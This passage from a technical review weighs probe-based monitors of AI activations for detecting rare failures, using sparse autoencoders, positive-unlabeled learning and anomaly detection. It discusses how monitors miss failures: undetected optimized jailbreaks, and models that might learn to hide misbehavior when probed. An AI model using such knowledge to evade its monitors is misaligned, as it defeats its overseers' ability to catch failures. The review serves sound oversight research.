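To check whether the SAE had lost information, Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe's AUROC was only about 0.002 below the raw probe's on familiar data, so tests on familiar data alone would barely have shown a loss, but it was 0.039 to 0.048 lower on the shifted set. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 would cut recall from 98% to 51% at a 1% false-positive rate, and from 74% to 8% at a 0.01% rate.

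The SAEs did help the raw probe indirectly. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the classes. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the raw probe would presumably have learned them and generalized worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a period. They found it using an SAE latent, but they could also find it without an SAE, by running a probe on raw activations over 2.8 million tokens of unlabeled text and looking at where the probe scored highest. A monitoring team could do the same with a probe trained on ten failures. If the top-scoring unlabeled records shared only a programming language, the probe would have learned to detect that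 language instead of failure.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that logistic regression on raw activations generally did better than SAE probes on eight tasks with shifted test data, including translated text and altered names. In one task, a single SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. The latent did not activate at all on the French translation, so it represented the English words rather than the idea.

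Heindrich and colleagues had more mixed results with a more abstract property, whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used 2,000 labeled examples, half of them answerable, to select single latents from an SAE with 131,000 latents. The best latents were about 80% accurate on that dataset, compared with 90% for a linear probe on raw activations. On other datasets, the performance of both the latents and the raw probe varied widely. Both did well on equations with missing variables. Some latents also did well on questions that required recognizing a celebrity, but the raw probe did not.

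Heindrich and colleagues found latents in an earlier layer that worked well on three of the other datasets, but these were not the latents selected using the original labels. Using more latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not improve transfer beyond that of the best single latent. A team may therefore miss a useful latent if its labels lead it to choose a different one.

### Where learned features did better

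Two companies report better results for SAEs. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. Their SAE had about half a million latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens of general text, then 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They tested probes for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews, using balanced training sets of varying size.

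Given enough labels, max-pooled SAE probes generally beat raw probes on the last token. With few labels, the SAE probes did worse than raw probes on film reviews, apparently because most of the evidence about sentiment was in the last token and pooling added noise from the others. Tillman and Mossing tested whether probes trained on English worked on other languages, and whether probes trained on one text format worked on another. In two of four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than raw probes that had scored similarly on data like their training data.

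Pooling may explain much of the advantage here too. Max-pooling raw activations did not help, as expected, since a single number in a raw activation usually has no meaning by itself. Tillman and Mossing did not include an attention probe on raw activations. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, that comparison removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes detectors for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the detectors only on synthetic data, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese. The SAE probes, which Rakuten deployed, had higher recall on the real messages than any of the probes trained on raw activations, including attention probes, and their performance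 fell much less between synthetic and real data.

This is a developer's account of its own product, but it includes unfavorable results. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probe when detections had to cover exactly the right words and beat it when partial coverage was enough. On English-only synthetic data, the SAE probe did not beat the raw probe. Goodfire suggests its results may differ from earlier ones because the shift to real data was larger, the SAE had fewer latents for its size, the task was to classify individual tokens, or much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

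Goodfire also found that SAE probes were generally more robust to wrong labels, but the wrong labels in that test confused one type of personal data with another, such as a phone number with an address. A monitoring team that labels its whole unlabeled pool "normal" makes a different error, because it labels any failures in the pool as normal. The test does not show whether SAE probes would also be more robust to that error.

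### What a single-feature score measures

Diffusion models of activations look much better than SAEs in some tests. Luo and colleagues used the same 113 tasks to compare features from Llama 8B, first by finding the best single feature for each task and then by training probes on all features together:

| Features | Number available | Average AUROC, best single feature | Average AUROC, all features |
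|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model units | 98,304 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Raw neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Numbers in the raw activation | 4,096 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SAE latents | 131,072 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The raw neurons are units inside the language model's layer, computed just before the activation. They need no encoder and no unlabeled training data, yet they account for about half of the diffusion model's advantage over the raw activation. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues conclude from the tie at 0.94 that the concepts are spread over many numbers in the raw activations, leaving little room for a learned model to do better. They consider the single-feature test more informative because it shows which method isolates concepts best. Isolating concepts is a reasonable aim for interpretability, but a monitor need not be limited to one feature. If the scores of positive and negative examples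 follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.87 corresponds to 23% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and 0.94 corresponds to 45%.

Even when a detector uses only one feature, finding the right one can take many labels. Luo and colleagues used each task's training labels to shortlist 512 features, fitted a classifier to each feature, and kept the one that did best on labeled validation data.

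With only ten labeled failures, this search would be unreliable because unrelated units could score well by luck. Suppose a team has ten failures, a very large number of checked normal records, and 98,304 units unrelated to the failure. Each unit's AUROC would vary around 0.5 by chance. If the units are independent and the team can use either high or low values as the warning sign, the best of them would have an AUROC of about 0.87. The diffusion model's best units averaged about the same on test data, so a unit that detected the failure would often score lower than an unrelated one. With 100 labeled failures, the best unrelated unit would reach only about 0.63, and a good unit would be easy to identify.

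Real units are not independent, so there are fewer separate chances for one to match the labels by luck. Learned features can make the final classifier simpler, but the team must still use its labels to select the 16 or 128 latents for an SAE probe from many thousands. That search is hard because latents can also match the labels by luck.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, October 2026), a smaller study, also compared single features. It used three language models with 360 million to 600 million parameters and three tasks: recognizing emotions, news topics and the sentiment of film reviews. For each model and task, Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on activations from 2,400 texts. They used 600 labeled texts to select one latent per class and tested those latents on another 1,200. For comparison, they selected raw coordinates in the same way.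 Each coordinate measures the activation along one of a set of perpendicular directions taken from the model's output layer.

The selected raw coordinates had a higher AUROC than the average SAE in all 18 settings, by 0.0002 to 0.1838. The settings are nine pairs of model and task, each with two SAE sparsity levels, so every raw score appears twice and the evidence is weaker than 18 independent comparisons would be. The smallest gap, 0.5650 against 0.5648, is much smaller than the spread among the three SAEs in that average, which scored from 0.5462 to 0.5792. Many of the scores for emotions and film reviews were also not far above chance.

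The result was clearer for news topics. The raw coordinates scored 0.85 to 0.87, while SAEs with eight active latents scored 0.67 to 0.71 and SAEs with 32 scored 0.80 to 0.83. But the SAEs were trained on only 2,400 texts, which is very little for an SAE, and larger SAEs might do better.

Xiao and Wilson mainly studied a way of rescaling activations before SAE training to undo the unequal weights that the output layer gives to different directions. On one of their two measures, the rescaling improved reconstruction in all 18 settings. On the two models they set aside for the final test, the rescaling changed detection AUROC by less than 0.01 in eight of 12 settings, raised it by more in two and lowered it by more in two. Better reconstruction did not reliably produce better detectors, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found with artificial data.

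### Descriptions and synthetic examples as substitutes for labels

Prompting the model is an alternative to using unlabeled activations when labels are scarce. Tillman and Mossing gave GPT-4o a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and trained a raw probe on the activation at the last token. This method, which they call prompted probing, was broadly the most data-efficient they tried, and its advantage over an ordinary raw probe was largest when labels were scarcest. It also transferred to shifted data at least as well as the ordinary probe.

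The question specifies what the model should look for, which unlabeled activations cannot do. A team can therefore use prompted probing only for failures it can describe. The method also takes extra compute, because the model must process each record again with the question attached. Tillman and Mossing warn that the method could fail if a model had learned to recognize such questions and hide misbehavior.

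They also tried a method that finds the direction along which the differences between pairs of prompted activations vary most. It uses labels only to decide which end of that direction means "yes". In some tests with few labels, this method was competitive with prompted probing, but it never beat reading off the model's own answer to the question. Using labels to pair examples from opposite classes made little or no difference. The classes in these tests were broadly similar in size. If failures made up 1 in 10,000 records, only about 1 random pair in 5,000 would contain one, and the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect something other than failure.

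McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on high-stakes and low-stakes conversations written by GPT-4o, then continued training on a few labeled conversations from the datasets that stood in for deployment. Adding 32 of these, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUROC. With more, the probe outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompted to judge the same conversations. Probes trained only on the deployment examples did much worse when there were few of them, and the synthetic data still helped with 256 deployment examples.

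McKenzie and colleagues also found that simple probes work better when labels are scarce. Attention probes needed about 100 training examples to overtake a probe that averages over all tokens. They did not test learned features, so their experiment leaves open whether an SAE would have helped further. Synthetic failures plus a few dozen real examples are still a practical baseline, and a team should check whether they would do as well before attributing a gain to unlabeled activations. Like prompts, synthetic failures are limited because someone has to know what the failure looks like to write them.

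### Do sparse probes test the SAE?

The results from Smith and colleagues started an argument about what a failed SAE probe means. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such experiments do not test whether an SAE has divided activations into the right concepts. Even if that division were perfect and complete, Marks would not necessarily expect a probe on a few latents to generalize much better than a probe on raw activations. Marks thinks the experiments test a broader hypothesis, that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. If this is false, the problem is not specific to SAEs.

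Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind experiment and the 113-task comparison, replied that the probing result was only one reason for losing confidence in SAEs. He also cited their failures on other tasks and known defects such as feature absorption. But he maintained that the probing result still counts against them. Slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE is poor at finding it.

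The probe on the reconstruction could use everything the SAE had kept, so its loss of 0.039 to 0.048 on the shifted set can't come from restricting it to a few latents. The SAE had discarded or distorted relevant information, and Marks accepts poor reconstruction as a legitimate criticism of SAEs. The objection could explain only the additional shortfall of probes that use a few latents.

Marks considers a different experiment fair, in which a person decides which latents a classifier may use based on what they mean. Marks and colleagues had earlier used this method to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender, without any gender labels. Marks has since noted that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it seemed. The method would suit a team whose ten failures all involve the same programming language, because the team could exclude the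 latents for that language without collecting failures in others.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried automating this selection. For tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but most of the loss from the shift remained. Even an accurately described latent can fail to transfer, as the "living room" latent did in French. These results don't rule out larger gains from careful human selection.

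For a monitoring team, the negative results hold on either interpretation, because the team needs higher recall whether or not the SAE has found the model's true concepts. The disagreement does affect what to try next. If Nanda is right, better SAEs could make better probes. On Marks's view, a team should select latents by their meanings instead of relying on a handful of labels.

### Scarce labels and rare failures

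Few labels and rare failures are separate problems, and these experiments provide much more evidence about the first. That evidence comes from the small training sets of Kantamneni and colleagues, the low end of Tillman and Mossing's range, and the 32 deployment examples of McKenzie and colleagues. The other experiments used hundreds or thousands of labels, or did not vary the number in the main comparison. They show which features contain usable information, but not whether a team could find that information with only ten examples of failure.

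Nearly all the tests concern properties common in ordinary text, such as sports, sentiment, news topics and personal names. In the most unbalanced tests that Kantamneni and colleagues ran, the rarer class still made up 5% of examples, 500 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 examples. If SAE features don't help probes with common properties, they seem even less likely to help with rare failures, because training does little to make an encoder represent them.

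But common properties may also be so easy for raw probes that a good encoder adds little. In the worked example with ten labeled failures, a good encoder helped a lot when the failure shifted activations slightly but hardly at all when the shift was large. A subtle failure could therefore benefit more from a good encoder than results on the 113 tasks suggest. None of these experiments tested a failure that had a weak signal and only a handful of labels and was also rare in the encoder's training data.

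Most of these comparisons report AUROC. Of the studies that tested few labels, only McKenzie and colleagues also report recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but without an SAE probe for comparison. SAE probes and raw-activation probes could therefore catch different numbers of rare failures even if their average AUROC is the same.

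## Using unlabeled activations as a picture of normal behavior

A team can use unlabeled activations as examples of normal behavior without learning new features from them. It can train a probe to distinguish a few labeled failures from the many unlabeled activations, or model the unlabeled activations alone and flag whatever doesn't fit. Both methods treat failures hidden in the unlabeled data as normal and harmless behavior missing from it as suspicious.

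### Many negatives for each failure

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the first approach on spam emails and on an honesty benchmark, in which prompts pressure a model to contradict what it believes. They compared probes trained on every available negative with probes trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives. The table shows what the extra negatives added, averaged over the five types of probe with the highest AUROC:

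| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

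With 50 or more positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappeared, although recall on the honesty task still improved. On text messages, the extra negatives lowered recall at both sizes. The probe may have learned more about ordinary email, which helps little in recognizing ordinary text messages.

The worked example with ten labeled failures suggests why the gain shrinks. There, the difference-of-means probe used a known normal mean. If the team has to estimate that mean from m negatives, the gap between failures and normal records, in standard deviations, becomes

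s² / √(s² + k/n + k/m)

where s is the size of the shift, k = 4,096 the number of dimensions and n the number of failures. With s = 10 and ten failures, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 83% with ten negatives and 98% with 1,750. With 100 failures, it is above 99.9% with either 100 negatives or 1,750. Starting from a balanced set, unlimited extra negatives help exactly as much as doubling both classes. They remove the uncertainty about normal records but not the uncertainty about failures, which soon dominates.

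Spam is also an easy target. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails that the model could classify correctly, to test whether a probe could detect a distinction the model could already make. They warn that a probe that works on spam may not work on new and complex forms of misalignment.

They also had GPT-4o-mini read the one to ten real spam emails and write more to use as synthetic positives. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling worked best. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance generally fell, especially when the team started with very few real emails, though SAE probes kept improving. Some of the synthetic emails were very similar to each other, and a model might struggle even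 more to write varied examples of a failure at the edge of its abilities.

### When nobody has checked the negatives

All the negatives in those experiments had labels. A team that uses unchecked records instead has positive-unlabeled data, which consists of some labeled positives and an unlabeled pool containing both classes. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the methods for this setting. A record can lack a label because it is normal or because nobody has found the failure, and the team can't tell which from the data alone.

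The standard solution rewrites the average loss so that it needs no labeled normal records. Let ℓ₁ be the loss on a record if it is a failure and ℓ₀ the loss if it is normal. With base rate π, and writing F for failures and N for normal records, a detector's average loss, or risk, is

R = π E_F[ℓ₁] + (1 − π) E_N[ℓ₀]

The pool U is a mixture of the two classes, so E_U[ℓ₀] = π E_F[ℓ₀] + (1 − π) E_N[ℓ₀]. Solving this for the normal part and substituting gives

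R = π E_F[ℓ₁] + E_U[ℓ₀] − π E_F[ℓ₀]

The method treats the whole pool as normal, then uses the labeled failures to estimate how much loss the hidden failures contributed and subtracts that amount. With 100 hidden failures and ten labeled ones, each labeled failure represents ten hidden ones.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed that the subtraction can make the estimated risk negative when a flexible classifier gives the labeled positives extreme scores, even as the classifier's real performance gets worse. They say this rarely happens with linear models, but it can happen with only ten failures in 4,096 dimensions. In the worked example, the probe scores the ten failures it was trained on at least 20 standard deviations above the normal mean, while the highest of a million normal records scores about five above it. Training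 with the logistic loss could then lower the estimated risk without limit by scaling up the weights.

They fix this by replacing the last two terms with zero whenever their sum is negative. This stops the estimate from falling below zero, but in the worked example many different probes could bring it close to zero, so it gives little basis for choosing among them. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) aims for a version of this estimator with a loss suited to rare positives and to hidden positives that are hard to separate from negatives. A monitoring team faces both conditions.

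The theory is favorable to large unchecked pools. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that, under mild conditions, positive-unlabeled learning has a better error guarantee than ordinary supervised learning when

π/√n_F + 1/√n_U < (1 − π)/√n_N

where n_F, n_U and n_N are the numbers of labeled failures, unlabeled records and checked normal records. With ten failures, a million unlabeled records and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the pool beats any checked set of fewer than about 940,000 records. But the guarantee concerns average loss, to which rare failures contribute almost nothing.

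### Does the team need to know the base rate?

The formula needs π, which can't be estimated from positive-unlabeled data without a further assumption, for example that some identifiable part of the data contains only failures. As Bekker and Davis explain, a shortage of labels could mean that failures are rare or that the team has found few of them. Ten confirmed failures are consistent with ten failures in all or with 110. The team also can't choose π by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest estimated risk. According to *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019), setting π to 1 and calling every record a failure gives the minimum estimate, zero. Validating on records that have been checked and found normal would expose that mistake.

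Kiryo and colleagues tested values of π up to 20% too low or too high, on datasets where positives made up 40 to 50% of the examples. Values that were too low generally did more harm than ones that were too high. A monitoring team's estimate of π could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the failures OpenAI tracks differ in frequency by four orders of magnitude.

A team that only wants to rank records often doesn't need π. Suppose each failure has the same chance c of being among the labeled ones. The probability that a record at x is labeled a failure is c·η(x), where η(x) is the probability that it is a failure. A classifier that treats every unlabeled record as normal estimates c·η(x), which ranks records in the same order as η(x). Weighting the classes by the true base rate could hurt, because it gives ten failures together a 10,000th of the pool's weight. Tyagi and Heimersheim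 instead weighted the two classes equally when training their linear and SAE probes.

Hidden failures can also distort the alarm threshold. Suppose a pool of a million unlabeled records contains 100 hidden failures. If a team sets the threshold so that 1% of the pool exceeds it, the failures are at most 100 of those 10,000 records and barely change the threshold. But if the team wants to catch 80% of failures and have half of all flags be real, only about 80 normal records can exceed the threshold, a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. A team that treats the whole pool as normal would choose a threshold that 80 records exceed, and most of those would be failures. That threshold would be too high. If the scores of normal records and failures follow bell curves of equal width, the share of failures caught would fall from 80% to about 66%. A team that wants very few false alarms therefore has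 to check the highest-scoring records for failures before setting the threshold.

### How much harm do hidden failures do?

Failures hidden in the unlabeled data barely affect the simplest probe when they are rare. In the worked example, 100 hidden failures in a million records move the estimated normal mean by one ten-thousandth of the failure shift. The probe's direction doesn't change at all if these failures are of the same kind as the labeled ones, and it barely changes if they are of another kind.

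A classifier that fits its training labels more closely can be harmed much more. Suppose one latent is active on every failure and on nothing else, and another is active on every coding session. The pool has a million records, including 50,000 harmless coding sessions. All ten labeled failures happened during coding, so both latents are active on them. The next table gives the scores from logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients and equal total weight for the two classes. A score above zero means "failure".

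| Type of record | No hidden failures | 100 hidden coding failures | 100 hidden medical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding failure | 10.3 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| Medical failure | 6.1 | 4.9 | −1.3 |
| Harmless coding session | −7.5 | −7.6 | −7.3 |

When the pool contains no hidden failures, the classifier relies mostly on the failure latent, so it also recognizes medical failures it has never seen. Hidden coding failures barely change this. But if the pool contains 100 medical failures labeled "normal", the classifier learns that the failure latent alone is not enough, and it misses every medical failure at a cutoff of zero. They still score higher than harmless coding sessions, so a lower cutoff would catch them. With a much weaker penalty, the two groups' scores are close, and the team could hardly catch the medical failures without flagging 5% of all traffic.

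Automatically removing suspected failures from the unlabeled pool may not help. Many of the methods that Bekker and Davis describe first select "reliable negatives", the unlabeled records least like the labeled positives, and then train on those. This removes hidden failures of the known kind, which do little harm, but keeps failures of other kinds, which can do a lot of harm.

A smaller pool is safer. If the base rate is 1 in 10,000, a random sample of 1,750 records, the number of negatives in the spam experiment, has an 84% chance of containing no failures. In the worked example, that many negatives provide nearly all the benefit of an unlimited number. If the failure is as common as the reward hacking that Goodfire measured, at least half of the sample could be failures, and the team would have to check it.

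### Labeled failures are not a random sample

Treating the pool as normal preserves the ranking only if every failure is equally likely to have a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, point out that labeled examples are often the ones that are easier to get or more obviously positive. If e(x) is the chance that a failure at x has a label, the classifier learns e(x)·η(x) instead of c·η(x). If e(x) is zero for some kind of failure, the classifier gives that kind the lowest possible score.

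A milder bias can leave the ranking unchanged. Bekker and Davis describe a model in which failures that look more like normal records are less likely to have labels, so e(x) rises with η(x). The product e(x)η(x) then rises with η(x) too, so both rank records in the same order. The ranking can be wrong when the chance of getting a label depends on something else, such as whether the existing monitor can detect the failure.

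Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, studied this problem in reverse. They treated safe runs as the positive class to help reviewers find false alarms among the agent runs that safety monitors had flagged. In their four main settings, 39 to 58% of alarms were false. The labeled positives in each setting were 40 verified safe runs that the monitor had passed, and the hidden positives were safe runs that it had wrongly flagged.

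Eight existing positive-unlabeled methods did poorly at ranking false alarms above real ones. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.475 to 0.594, compared with 0.552 for the monitors' scores. The method from Kiryo and colleagues also scored 0.552. Yan and colleagues then adjusted the labeled examples to look more like flagged runs, reduced the penalty for ranking plausible false alarms highly, and combined several models' rankings. This raised AUROC to 0.617. About 23 of the first 27 alarms in their method's queue were false, compared with 17 for the best existing method and 12 for the monitors' scores.

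These methods all used the safety monitors' representations rather than the agents' activations, but a team has the same selection problem if all its labeled failures come from its current monitor.

### Modeling normal activations first

The second approach uses no failures in training. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) modeled activations from about 206,000 safe responses from each of six language models, using one activation per response, at the final token. They set aside a fifth of the responses for testing. The safe set included math, code and instruction-following data, along with the harmless parts of the benchmarks used for testing. These responses had in effect already been checked as normal, so the experiment doesn't show how hidden failures would affect the method.

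Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the safe activations and use it to convert each one into 16,384 latents.
2. Divide the safe records into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which assigns each record to the nearest cluster center.
3. Find the latents that are active most often across the whole safe set, and keep only the top 25 to 400.
4. For a new record, find the nearest cluster center and add up the absolute differences between the record and the center on the latents kept.
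5. Flag the record if this sum exceeds a threshold.

For this to work, failures only need to lie far from the centers of normal clusters. They don't have to form their own clusters, as the cluster assumption requires. A second version learns which latents to keep for each cluster, fine-tunes the autoencoder for some clusters, and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

Chen and colleagues tested both detectors on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The following ranges cover the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

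| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on safe and unsafe examples | 0.972–0.993 | 90.5–96.4% |
| Learned selection of latents | 0.896–0.919 | 45.0–71.9% |
| Most frequent latents | 0.856–0.937 | 26.4–67.5% |
| Mixture of bell curves, raw activations | 0.861–0.942 | 38.1–72.5% |
| Distance from the mean relative to spread, raw activations | 0.843–0.914 | 40.9–64.1% |

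The best detector trained without unsafe examples trailed the supervised probe by 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC on each model. Chen and colleagues consider this gap acceptable because the detector doesn't require knowing the harms in advance. The difference in recall is much larger. On LLaMA3-8B, the simpler detector caught 46% of unsafe responses and the probe caught 91%, at a false-positive rate far too high for monitoring rare failures.

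The sparse autoencoder doesn't appear essential either, since a mixture of bell curves fitted to raw activations did about as well. Chen and colleagues argue that the methods work because normal activations are locally sparse, meaning that similar records activate the same few latents. This has some support on LLaMA3-8B, where 22 directions account for 90% of the variation within a typical cluster, compared with 72 across the whole safe set. But choosing the most frequent latents separately for each cluster, which should exploit local sparsity more directly, lowered average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe records also mostly activated the same selected latents, so the useful signal was how strongly each latent was active.

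The method trains without labels, but Chen and colleagues chose its settings by AUROC, which requires labeled unsafe examples. These settings greatly affect performance. On Ministral 8B, the simpler detector scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100. On Qwen3 8B with 100 clusters, keeping 50 latents gave 0.378 and keeping 200 gave 0.915. On GPT-oss 20B, keeping 50 latents worked better than keeping 200. A team with ten confirmed failures would have to choose these settings using a very noisy estimate of AUROC.

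### Unfamiliar but harmless text

An anomaly detector can flag behavior that is new but harmless. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless data missing from the safe set: 10,042 examples from a test of commonsense sentence completion and 43,835 from a collection of helpful conversations. When these were included as negatives, the simpler detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, so on those the detector usually scored harmless examples as more anomalous than unsafe ones. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses flagged 12 to 92% of the unfamiliar harmless examples.

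They corrected this with labels. Each cluster c gets its own two numbers, and the new score is

g(x) = a_c · s(x) + b_c

where s(x) is the original anomaly score. They fit the numbers by logistic regression on a labeled sample, with a penalty that pulls clusters with few labels toward a fit on the whole sample. With labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, the simpler detector's AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.986, and the second version reached 0.976 to 0.990. Both flagged at most 4.1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples.

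One percent is a lot of labels here. The sample contains about 3,140 of the roughly 314,000 unsafe examples and about 539 of the 53,877 unfamiliar harmless ones, in addition to half of the familiar safe examples. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a team would have to review about 31 million random records to find 3,140 failures.

Chen and colleagues' smallest sample is closer to a monitoring team's situation, with 0.003% of each set, or about nine unsafe examples and one or two unfamiliar harmless ones. With this sample, the simpler detector's AUROC was 0.730 to 0.892, still better than without calibration on every model. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, those AUROCs correspond to a recall of 7 to 28% at a 1% false-positive rate.

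Calibration and testing also used the same kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues drew the labeled unsafe examples at random from the pool that supplied the test examples, and did the same with the two harmless datasets. On each model, half of the unsafe examples fell into two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fell into one to three others. The fit can therefore raise the scores of clusters that contain known harms and lower the scores of clusters that contain the new harmless data. A new kind of failure that lands in a cluster with lowered scores would become harder to catch. The reason for using an anomaly detector was its independence from known harms, and calibration reduces that independence.

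### What the theorem leaves open

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how often the simpler detector, fitted to n safe records, disagrees on new safe records with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe data. Apart from errors in the clustering, the bound shrinks roughly as √(K·m/n), where K is the number of clusters, assumed to be of similar size, and m is the largest number of selected latents that vary within any one cluster. The bound depends on the total number of latents only through its logarithm, which suggests that having 16,384 of them needn't make the problem hopeless.

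The bound includes the clustering errors as unknown quantities, and the proof does not show that they shrink as the pool grows. The theorem also assumes the autoencoder is fixed in advance or trained on separate data, but in the experiments it was trained on the same safe records.

Another condition is that the last latent selected must be active on more of the safe records than the first one left out. With the roughly 165,000 records available for fitting, this gap must be at least 2.6 percentage points for the theorem to guarantee 95% confidence in selecting the right latents. When the detector keeps 400 latents, as on LLaMA3-8B, adjacent latents in the frequency ranking differ by at most 0.25 percentage points on average, so the condition probably fails. Mixing up two latents with nearly equal frequencies may do little harm, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

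The theorem doesn't guarantee that the ideal detector catches failures. Chen and colleagues state that this depends on the unsafe data as well as on local sparsity. If a failure has ordinary values on every selected latent, even unlimited safe data won't make it look anomalous. They also tested jailbreaks optimized to stop the model from refusing, but not to lower the anomaly score. The attacks succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 to Qwen2-1.5B, and the detector flagged none of them.

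## When the strongest pattern in the activations is not the failure

A detector can learn the wrong thing even when the activations contain all the information it needs. This can happen when another feature is more salient than the failure. The salience of a feature is the share of the variation in the unlabeled activations that it accounts for. If a feature is present in a share p of records and shifts their activations by a distance a, its salience is

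p(1 − p)a² / V

where V is the total variance over all dimensions. Suppose coding sessions make up 5% of traffic and shift activations by 10 standard deviations, while a failure with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 shifts them by 3. Coding is then more than 5,000 times as salient as the failure.

A feature's share of the variance in a model's activations doesn't measure its importance to the model's computation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, but in its last hidden layer the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%. The leading principal components showed clear clusters for the simple property and almost no trace of the complex one. Properties that were more common in the training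 data also accounted for more of the variance.

The case against relying on unlabeled activations is that methods without labels find the most salient features, and a failure is usually less salient than the topic, the format or the model's persona. With only a few labels, one of these features may happen to coincide with the known failures, and the detector may learn it instead. Attempts to identify a model's beliefs without labels have tested these claims about salience.

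### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover the right answer from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs yes-or-no questions but no answers. For each question it creates a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except that one answers "Yes" (x⁺) and the other "No" (x⁻). It records an activation for each, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻, so that the words themselves no longer separate the two groups. Finally, it trains a linear probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to minimize the average of

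[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second penalizes the probe for answering 0.5 to everything.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for bias toward one answer, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

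They concluded that truth is a salient feature. As evidence, they classified questions by the top principal component of the differences between the two activations in each pair. This was 70.1% accurate, even though it ignores the consistency condition. But the pairing had already removed most competing features, because anything that affects both texts equally, such as topic, cancels in the difference. Activations from real traffic don't come in pairs that differ only in whether the model misbehaved.

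### Any feature can satisfy the objective

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that the CCS objective isn't specific to truth. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions an animal, and let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the minimum loss, and its answer to every question is h.

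A second theorem shows that any probe can be changed to give any pattern of answers without changing its loss, if the loss is slightly corrected to treat 0 and 1 symmetrically. Replacing each of the probe's two outputs for a question with 1 minus its value reverses the answer to that question but leaves the loss the same, and this can be done for any set of questions.

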